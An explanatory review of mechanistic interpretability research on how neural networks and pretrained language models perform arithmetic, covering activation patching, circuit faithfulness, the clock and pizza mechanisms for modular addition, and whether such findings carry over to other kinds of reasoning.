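# How well interpretability results on arithmetic carry over to other kinds of reasoning

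## How mechanisms are studied, and why arithmetic is the usual test

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out what those parts compute. The parts and their computation together form the mechanism. To study reasoning in language models, researchers have very often started with arithmetic, including sums as short as 44 + 22.

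People don't need a language model for such sums, but those who build, use and regulate these models want to know how a model draws a conclusion from premises, plans several steps ahead, or keeps track of what another person believes. Research on arithmetic helps answer those questions only to the extent that its findings carry over. Evidence on whether the findings carry over comes from small networks trained only on sums, analyses of the internals of full language models, searches for an arithmetic mechanism inside another task, comparisons of many tasks in one model, and separate studies of logic, planning and social reasoning. Interpreting this evidence requires some familiarity with the experimental tools and a clear idea of what "carrying over" could mean.

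### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of how four language models do arithmetic, reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. The prompt "44 + 22 =" is therefore four tokens ("44", "+", "22" and "=").

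At each token the model holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn takes these vectors as input and adds something to them. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position (here the equals sign) into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. A model that can add gives its highest score to the token 66.

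Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is made up of neurons. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. The vector at the equals sign can reflect the 44, the plus sign and the 22 only because attention heads copy information from those positions. The MLP transforms the information at one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that number. For example, a neuron might have a high activation whenever both operands are even, and so raise the scores of even answers.

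Because every part adds its output to the same stream, the input to any part is the sum of all the earlier parts' outputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and a connection from each node to every later one. Even GPT-2 small, a very small model by present standards, has 32,491 connections. A researcher can alter one of them and leave the rest alone.

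### Changing one activation at a time

Recording a model's activations shows which ones accompany an answer. To find out which ones cause it, researchers intervene on them, mainly through activation patching.

The prompts "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =" form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one detail that changes the correct answer, here from 66 to 22. The researcher runs the model on the subtraction and stores its activations. She then runs it on the addition, replaces the activation at one chosen place with the stored value, and lets the model finish. If the answer moves from 66 towards 22, information about the operator passes through that place. If the answer does not change, either the information does not pass through that place or another part of the model supplies the same information.

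Repeating the experiment at every position and layer gives a map of where overwriting changes the answer. If the researcher overwrites the residual stream at the operator's position before the first layer, the model in effect receives a minus sign and should answer 22. Overwriting the same position after the last layer should change nothing, because the answer comes from the equals sign and no attention heads remain to carry the change there. At the equals sign, overwriting has no effect in early layers and its full effect in late ones. The map shows the layers in between where attention heads copied the operator to the equals sign.

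The result can also depend on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. If the addition is the normal, "clean" prompt, a researcher can patch activations from the addition into the subtraction to find which are sufficient to restore the answer 66. She can also patch activations from the subtraction into the addition to find which of the addition's own activations are necessary for that answer. If two heads both bring the plus sign to the final position and either alone is enough, overwriting just one of them doesn't change the answer, so neither head looks necessary.

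A patching experiment can find only the parts of a model whose activations differ between its two prompts. Both example prompts contain 44 and 22 in the same places, so a part that carries only the first operand has the same activation in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. Finding the parts that carry the second operand takes a different pair, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 + 23 =". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, write that the second prompt largely defines the task. Researchers choose it differently. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses arithmetic pairs with the same operator and different operands, whereas Nikankin and colleagues drew the second prompt at random, so "226 - 68 =" could be paired with "21 + 17 =". The running example has a small flaw, because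 22 is both the answer to the subtraction and its second operand, so a model that merely copied the 22 would appear to have subtracted. Averaging over many pairs removes such coincidences.

A common measure of an effect's size is the logit difference, here the score of 66 minus the score of 22. Nikankin and colleagues instead averaged two relative changes in probability. Suppose patching one layer cuts the probability of 66 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 22 from 0.01 to 0.05. The fall counts as (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.3 = 2, the rise as (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.01 = 4, and the layer's effect is their average, 3.

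Patching parts one by one requires a separate run for each, which is impractical for a model with more than a million neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares models of that size, so it uses attribution patching, which quickly estimates what activation patching would show for every neuron at once. Each neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly the logit difference responds to a small change in that activation. A neuron with activation 0.8 on the addition, 0.2 on the subtraction and a gradient of 1.5 gets a score of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. A neuron that distinguishes the prompts but has no influence on the answer gets a score of zero.

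The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly. If the response is flat at the starting point, an important neuron can score close to zero. Hanna and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the gradient over five steps between the two prompts.

Ablation is a blunter intervention, in which the researcher removes or overwrites part of the model's activity and checks whether the behaviour survives. The simplest method is to set activations to zero, but zero may lie far outside a neuron's usual range, and then, as Han and colleagues point out, the model can fail for reasons unrelated to what that neuron does. Researchers can instead insert the neuron's average activation over many prompts (mean ablation) or its activation on another prompt. After mean ablation, a neuron has the same activation for 44 + 22 as for any other sum, so it can no longer help the model distinguish between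 them.

Researchers also use probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity off the activations. A probe that recovers 66 from the residual stream shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) therefore also intervened on the model. They shifted the activations along the directions their probes had found and checked whether the output changed to the number they had predicted.

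### Circuits, overlap and cross-task faithfulness

From the scores of individual parts, researchers assemble a circuit: a small subset of the model's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. They keep the highest-scoring parts, disable the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything patched) / (intact model's score − score with everything patched)

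Suppose that on "44 + 22 =" the intact model's logit for 66 is 5 higher than its logit for 22. Replacing every activation with its value from "44 - 22 =" changes the difference to −3. If the researcher instead keeps the circuit's connections at their values from the addition and takes all others from the subtraction, the difference is 3.8. The circuit has then recovered 6.8 of the 8 logits that separate the two conditions, so its faithfulness is 0.85.

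To compare arithmetic with another kind of reasoning, a researcher needs a second circuit, for the other task. That task could be a logic problem such as "Every wug is red. Max is a wug. Max is", with "Every wug is blue" in the partner prompt. Overlap, also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union, is the number of units the two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If each circuit has 100 neurons and 20 belong to both, then 180 neurons occur in at least one circuit and the overlap is 20 / 180, or 0.11, which looks low for circuits that share a fifth of their neurons. Overlap also falls when circuits differ in size. For example, a circuit of 50 neurons that lies entirely inside one of 500 has an overlap with it of only 0.1.

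Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task reproduces the model's behaviour on another. To test an arithmetic circuit on logic, the researcher runs the model on a logic prompt, keeps the circuit's connections at their normal values, and overwrites all the others with values from the partner prompt. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, make explicit that only the list of connections is carried over from arithmetic, so no activations from a sum are used. If the intact model scores "red" above "blue" by 4 logits, overwriting every connection gives −4, and keeping only the arithmetic circuit gives −2.4, then the circuit has recovered 1.6 of 8 logits and its cross-task faithfulness is 0.2. In some comparisons, Kisako and colleagues also divide this score by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit. If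 the logic circuit reaches 0.8 on logic, the arithmetic circuit's relative score is 0.25.

Overlap and faithfulness can disagree. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a country's capital with its circuit for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). Their node overlap was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference. It also gives every connection equal weight, although a few may account for most of the performance on several tasks. For this reason, Kisako and colleagues warn against treating low overlap as proof that two mechanisms are independent.

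Overlap also depends heavily on the unit being compared. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared whole components, the circuits for any two tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 under one scoring method. When it compared single neurons, overlap never exceeded 0.19 in any model, except between two tasks taken from the same science quiz. One MLP holds thousands of neurons, so two tasks can easily use the same MLP but hardly any of the same neurons.

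### Four senses of carrying over

A finding about arithmetic can hold for another task in four senses, and a result that settles one may not settle the others.

In the most literal sense, a result carries over when the heads and neurons that handle 44 + 22 also help process the sentence about Max. Overlap measures how many of these parts the two tasks share, and cross-task faithfulness tests whether the shared parts are enough to do the other task.

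Two tasks can also share a computation without sharing the components that perform it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found a case close to this in models that accept both text and images. They gave the models five tasks, including two-operand arithmetic, each posed once in writing and once as a picture. On average, the circuits for the two formats had only 18% of their components in common. A good share of the computation still carried over, since the components that process the question could be swapped between formats with little loss, as could those that produce the answer.

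A component can also count towards the overlap without doing anything arithmetical in the logic task. For example, an attention head that copies the plus sign to the final position in arithmetic problems might copy the word "red" there in the logic task.

Mechanisms can also resemble each other more loosely, in their general organisation. In arithmetic, attention heads might gather the operands and the operator at the equals sign, where neurons apply many narrow rules. Each rule covers some inputs, and their combined effects give the answer. One rule might favour all numbers between 60 and 70, another all numbers that end in 6. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a bag of heuristics. A model could handle logic in the same way but with different heads and with rules about words, in which case the two tasks would share no individual part or rule.

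Finally, the research methods may carry over. Patching might work as well on the sentence about Max as on the sum, even if the two mechanisms have nothing in common. It might also fail where the mechanisms are identical, for example when the model answers in a paragraph of free text and no single token counts as the answer.

### What the tools demand of a task

Arithmetic is popular mostly because it suits these tools. Patching needs minimal pairs, preferably thousands of them, and changing one symbol in a sum almost always changes the answer. If each number is a single token, the two prompts also line up position by position. Mueller and colleagues produced about 75,000 items by enumerating all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers and phrasing the questions in several ways. Hanna and colleagues had 190 items for their task on capitals, which was limited by the number of countries. For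 a task on emotions, someone has to write "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost" and decide that Ali is joyful in one version and sad in the other. Han and colleagues, whose tasks include this example, also had to discard every pair whose two versions differed in their number of tokens.

A task also needs correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task by a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each, and a measure of success. For sums, a few lines of code provide all three. Exact answers also allow strict predictions. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), a patch succeeds only if the model outputs the other prompt's sum. A patch from "44 + 22 =" into "31 + 17 =" must therefore produce 66, which a random disturbance would almost never do. On a yes-or-no question, any damage that flips the answer looks like a success.

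The answers should be short, because a logit difference compares individual tokens. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues used only prompts with one-word answers and a fixed layout of positions, and they describe both restrictions as standard when searching for circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that when a model writes open-ended text, there may be no correct label to compare against, so the usual form of patching is not well defined. Kisako and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in tasks with longer answers, such as spelling out an expression in words, and scored only the first token in their main experiments.

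Arithmetic also has known candidate algorithms, which are much harder to write down for a task like working out how Ali feels. A model might add column by column and carry, as children learn to do, or it might have memorised a table of answers or found some method of its own. Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic to find out whether language models learn general procedures or memorise. Each candidate implies something that a patch can test. Column addition, for example, requires the model to hold a carried 1 somewhere. "44 + 25 =" gives 69 without a carry, while "44 + 26 =" gives 70 with one. If a researcher could find where the model holds the carry and patch only that from the second prompt into the first, a model that adds by column should keep the 9, add one to the tens, and answer 79. Neither prompt has that answer, so the result would be hard to explain without a carry.

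Researchers can adjust the difficulty of addition problems by changing the number of digits. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) sorts problems by the number of digits in each operand and looks for a separate circuit in each group. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* fits a curve to accuracy as the total number of digits grows. Adjusting the difficulty helps researchers choose problems that a model can solve, which matters because only a model that can do a task has a mechanism for doing it correctly. Mueller and colleagues measured 95% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for GPT-2 small on the benchmark's addition problems.

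Errors in arithmetic can also suggest what went wrong, whereas a wrong "yes" doesn't. A model that answers "44 + 22 =" with 76 has probably made a mistake in the tens, and one that answers 22 has either subtracted or copied an operand. Feucht and colleagues could even separate two steps within a single error. When a model named the wrong month for twenty months after October, patching its activations into an ordinary sum could show that it had correctly reached 30 but then failed to convert 30 into a month.

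The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has called work on algorithmic tasks "interpretability on easy mode". He was referring to networks trained from scratch, and gave three reasons: such a network normally learns only one task, researchers know the exact truth about the data and the best solution, and the network is tiny. His example was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He added that these tasks are good for practice and for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can check an explanation against the known truth. When researchers give the same sums to a large language model, they keep only the second advantage, because the model is large and has learned much besides arithmetic.

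Researchers now use arithmetic partly out of habit. Mueller and colleagues included it in their benchmark because it had already been studied extensively, and they chose two of their other tasks because those had not. Familiar tasks are useful for testing a new method because the results can be compared with earlier findings. But Mueller and colleagues caution that returning to the same tasks can produce progress on a narrow range of cases, a concern that is part of the wider dispute over which domain to study.

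### How arithmetic differs from other reasoning

Arithmetic is convenient to study partly because a sum has one correct answer, but this also makes it unusual. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples of deductive, abductive, causal and social reasoning. Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation for what one has observed. Such an explanation can be better or worse than its rivals, and new evidence can overturn it.

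Sums also depend very little on context or knowledge of the world. 44 + 22 is 66 in any context. In contrast, one of the physical problems in the study by Han and colleagues requires knowing that a calm lake reflects sunlight and ploughed earth absorbs it, which no rule in the prompt states. If the example about Ali added that he had won by cheating his best friend, "joyful" would no longer be the obvious answer. Deductive logic is closer to arithmetic in both respects, because the premises determine the conclusion and the reasoner doesn't need to know whether wugs exist.

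Even logic lacks the regular structure of numbers, though. Several research teams have found that language models encode numbers partly with Fourier features, which are internal directions that place each number on circles with different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so a number's position depends only on its last digit. The number 44 sits at 144 degrees and 22 at 72. Adding the angles gives 216 degrees, the position of 6, which is the last digit of their sum, 66. On a circle of period 100, adding the angles for 44 and 22 gives 237.6 degrees, the position of 66 itself.

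A model can represent values on a circle without computing by rotating around it, and Feucht and colleagues describe such a case. But a mechanism that did add angles would need inputs that lie on circles. Months and weekdays have the necessary cyclic order, unlike words such as "red", "Max" and "wug". Two other features of arithmetic, attention heads that copy a token to the final position and computation by many narrow rules, do not need cyclic inputs, so they could in principle appear in reasoning about anything.

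## Small models trained only on arithmetic

A small network trained from scratch on modular addition, which Nanda calls "easy mode", has so few possible inputs that researchers can try to explain all of its behaviour and check the explanation on every input. These explanations are among the most complete in the field, but researchers have disagreed about several of them.

### Modular addition as rotation

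In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes over the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

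The network adds by rotating. Its embedding, the table that gives each token its first vector, places every number on several circles. On one circle the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/P, P is the modulus and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The vector holds the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the values for *a* and *b* according to two identities from school trigonometry:

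cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the point for *a* + *b*. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the wrapping-around needs no extra step. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer *c* a score:

logit(c) = sum over all circles of α cos(w(a + b − c))

Here α is the weight of each circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so every term is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo P.

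On a clock face, P is 12 and, with k = 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next. To add 8 and 6, start with their angles. The 8 sits at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and the 6 sits at 180 degrees, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is the position of 2, the correct answer to 8 + 6 modulo 12. The candidate 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1. The same arithmetic makes February six months after August, and researchers have since given language models questions of that kind.

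A lead of 0.13 is small, and it shrinks as the modulus grows. On a single circle with modulus 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. Extra circles solve this problem by widening the lead. On a second clock face with k = 5, consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart, so 1 and 3 score −0.87 on that face and 0 in total, while the correct answer, 2, scores 2 in total. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, with a total of 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

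The researchers checked this account in several ways. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing the real activations with this expression raised the network's error by only 3%. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its error by 70%, which suggests that the account had not missed anything the network relied on.

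The account also explained the grokking. The rotation mechanism grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes over the data, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers.

Later research has extended the result to cases that first looked different. In networks trained on modular multiplication, earlier analyses found a jumble of nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the jumble to the analysis, which had arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5. A network that places numbers on circles by exponent can therefore multiply by adding angles, and a few clear frequencies reappear when the analysis orders the numbers the same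 way. Researchers looking for an arithmetic mechanism in another task could likewise miss it by using the wrong coordinates. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features and the same identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also solve the task by methods other than rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the rotation method, which they named the Clock. A version with constant attention, in which every position always receives the same weight, learned a different method, which they named the Pizza.

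The difference comes from what each network can compute easily. The trigonometric identities require multiplying a value from *a* by a value from *b*. Attention can do this because one input can set the weight that scales another. With constant attention, the network can only add the two vectors and pass the result to its neurons, which compute absolute values more easily than products.

The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 8 + 6, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees. For 1 + 1 and 0 + 2, which have the same answer, it lies at 30 degrees. These two directions form one straight line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. The resulting score on one circle is:

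logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 6 it is 0.87. For 8 + 2, whose points lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, so the factor is zero and all twelve answers get the same score. The model needs other circles to answer such sums.

This weakness gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. In the constant-attention network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the operands, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they reduced the network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at particular differences. With three circles, accuracy was 91%. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The researchers also varied the strength of attention between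 constant and normal, and found a sharp switch from one method to the other.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither of the two well-known algorithms, so these algorithms describe only some of the solutions that training can produce. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed numbers on circles, as did about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

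Researchers still use the tests that distinguish Clock from Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of them to networks trained on arithmetic modulo 31 with several learning rules, and it classified every network as Clock. A good fit to the Clock is weak evidence by itself that a network uses it, because in the same study the Clock's components explained 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the Pizza formula.

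### Do similar tasks lead to similar mechanisms?

Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar mechanisms. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that if it holds, findings from small models should transfer to the large ones that people use. If it doesn't, they argue, researchers would do better to develop automated methods that work on large models directly.

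Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into another, subject to a few rules. The numbers modulo 12 form a group under addition. So do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means carrying out one after the other. They trained two kinds of network on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm. The network turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

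Networks with different random starting weights used different sets of matrices, and the number of sets also varied. The researchers called this evidence for weak universality (networks share a family of solutions) and against strong universality (every network learns the same solution). They suggested that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of possible features, and that each network might learn some of them.

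Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Apart from one very simple case, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. The networks' neurons instead tested whether the result belonged to a particular set, called a coset. For example, one coset contains all 24 rearrangements of five objects that put object 5 in first place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the result.

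On this account, a neuron's two inputs should cancel exactly when the result is in its set. Reversing the sign of one input should therefore destroy the network's accuracy, but reversing both should do no harm. Accuracy was 0% with one sign reversed and 100% with both reversed. Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

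In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller account and turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. The less an explanation leaves out, the higher the guarantee can be. They tested 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but gave no guarantee for about half. The program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them, although Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation.

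They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results again seemed to support that method. An explanation can therefore pass sensible causal tests and still be wrong. The same could happen in research on language models, where interventions are usually the main evidence and nobody can try every input.

By 2025, universality looked doubtful even for modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) defended it in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* by describing the mechanisms more abstractly. They compare the mechanisms to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular problem into smaller ones. To find 8 + 6 modulo 12, for example, one can work out that the answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. The only such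 number from 0 to 11 is 2.

A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a range of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer gets the most support from the circles combined. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs, with one to four layers. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar shapes in the learned representations across hundreds of circuits.

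Whether the Clock and the Pizza are "the same" therefore depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search procedure with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza share a general organisation, but they combine their inputs by different formulas and have trouble with different sums. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture. For rearrangements, it relies on the coset circuits that Wu and colleagues found incomplete, and McCracken and colleagues did not study the many groups between rearrangements and modular addition.

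### Adding digit by digit

In these modular tasks, each number is a single token. A network that receives ordinary numbers one digit at a time learns a different mechanism. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers and write the six-digit answer from left to right. The network computes each answer digit separately, by adding the two digits in that column and checking for a carry from nearby columns on the right. When the researchers disabled the attention heads at one step, most of the errors were in the next digit to be written.

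Writing an answer from left to right makes carrying difficult, because the first digit can depend on the last column. In 44444 + 55556, the units add up to 10 and every other column to 9, so the carry runs through the whole number and gives 100000. The network used only the next one or two columns to the right, so it missed carries that began further away. Such cases are rare, since two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten. A network can therefore score very well on random sums without having a general method for carrying. Knowing the mechanism made it possible to predict which sums the network would get wrong, which its overall accuracy would not have revealed.

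Transformers can learn to avoid this failure. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports accuracy above 99.999% after training on more of the difficult cases. The networks sort the columns into those that always produce a carry, those that never do, and those that add up to 9 and so pass on any carry they receive. Before writing the first digit, they combine these labels to determine whether a carry reaches it. More than 40 models shared the same basic layout.

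### One addition module for numbers and variables

A network that needs addition in two kinds of problem could learn it twice or reuse it. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested which happens in a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. Each operand is either a number or a letter whose value is given in the prompt. Given "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", the network has to look up *b* and answer 36.

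In the first layer, attention copies each letter to the number assigned to it, so the 17 carries the label *b*. Attention also copies the operands, *b* and 19, to the final position. In the second layer, attention at the final position finds the number whose label matches *b* and copies the 17. The MLP then receives nearly the same vector as it would for 17 + 19.

Exoo and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the vectors that enter the MLP. The vectors were almost identical when the sums were the same, whether the prompt used letters or numbers, and much less similar when the sums differed. They also isolated the addition module and ran it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and it was right 99.94% of the time. Its neurons showed the familiar pattern of sines and cosines.

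The network learned to add plain numbers during the first 5,000 training steps. Soon afterwards it abruptly became better at looking up letters, and this lookup fed into the existing addition module. The network generalised well, with 99.4% accuracy on pairs of numbers that the researchers had withheld from training in every form, and 99.6% on problems with letters in positions where they had never appeared during training.

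In this network, the same parts perform the same computation in both kinds of problem, so addition carries over in the two most literal senses. But both problems contain a sum, and the lookup, the non-arithmetic part, depends on attention heads that match and copy labels. The experiment is therefore evidence that a network can reuse an arithmetic mechanism when another task needs arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism could help with a task that contains no arithmetic.

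The design also favoured sharing, because the researchers had removed the first layer's MLP, which left the network only one. The network could still have used separate neurons for letters and numbers, but a large model has many more places to learn addition twice. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, although a second run went through similar stages.

Models trained on ordinary text also learn under very different conditions. In their training data, 59 appears in prices, dates and page numbers as well as in sums, and the same neurons may have to handle all of these uses. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar constraint. Changes in attention, depth and how numbers are split into tokens were enough to produce different mechanisms even for addition. Establishing what Fourier features do in pretrained language models requires experiments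 on those models.

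## How pretrained language models do arithmetic

Researchers who study arithmetic in pretrained language models first found the layers that affect the answer, then the important neurons in those layers, and finally the pattern each neuron follows. The main studies broadly agree about the layers but disagree about how to describe the neurons.

### From the operands to the answer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how information flows through four models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. They asked the models questions in words, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", then patched one attention block or MLP at a time, using a second question with different operands.

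In GPT-J, patching had large effects in three places: the first MLP at the operands, the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggests that attention moves the operands to the end of the prompt and the late MLPs compute the answer. But the two questions used for patching differed in both their operands and their answers, so either difference could have caused a large effect.

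Stolfo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A layer that carries operands should still affect the output for these pairs, but a layer that holds only the result should not. In GPT-J, the last-token MLPs in the later half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed and 4.4% when they were the same. The other three models showed similar drops. The attention blocks kept roughly the same pattern in both experiments, as expected if they carry operands.

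The late MLPs matter much less when the model only has to repeat a number or recall a fact. Their share was 8.7% on questions like "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" and 4.2% on factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 output dimensions of one late MLP by their effect on each task. The top 400 dimensions for sums shared 22% or 23% with the top 400 for repeating a number, but only about 10% with the top 400 for facts, which is what two random rankings would give.

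A much smaller model uses a similar process to compare numbers. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense. It identifies a circuit in which the model's last MLPs raise the probability of years later than the starting year. Related tasks also activated the circuit. Comparing years is easier than addition because the model doesn't have to find a single correct number.

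### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues asked what the late MLPs compute. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, all the MLPs and only six attention heads had a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition. Subtraction and division also needed six heads, while multiplication needed 20 to reach 0.90.

Three of the heads were used for all four operations. One copied the first operand to the equals sign, another copied the operator, and the third copied the second operand. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers blocked information from earlier in the prompt from reaching the operand and operator positions. The heads were therefore copying individual tokens, not a partly computed result.

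A probe could accurately read the answer at the equals sign only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. In those layers, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and found recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. One in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Another responds when a subtraction's operands are equal, and raises the score of 0.

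These rules make up the bag of heuristics. A matching program assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The standard was fairly lenient, because a rule only had to cover more than 60% of the prompts on which the neuron was most active, and the program had many candidate rules to try.

A model could add 36 and 59 using three rules of these kinds. Suppose one neuron promotes results between 90 and 100, another promotes odd results, and a third promotes multiples of 5. None of them needs the sum as an input. For example, the neuron for odd results only has to respond when one operand is even and the other is odd. All three neurons promote 95, which is the only number they have in common. The first two also promote 93, the first and third promote 90, and the second and third promote 85.

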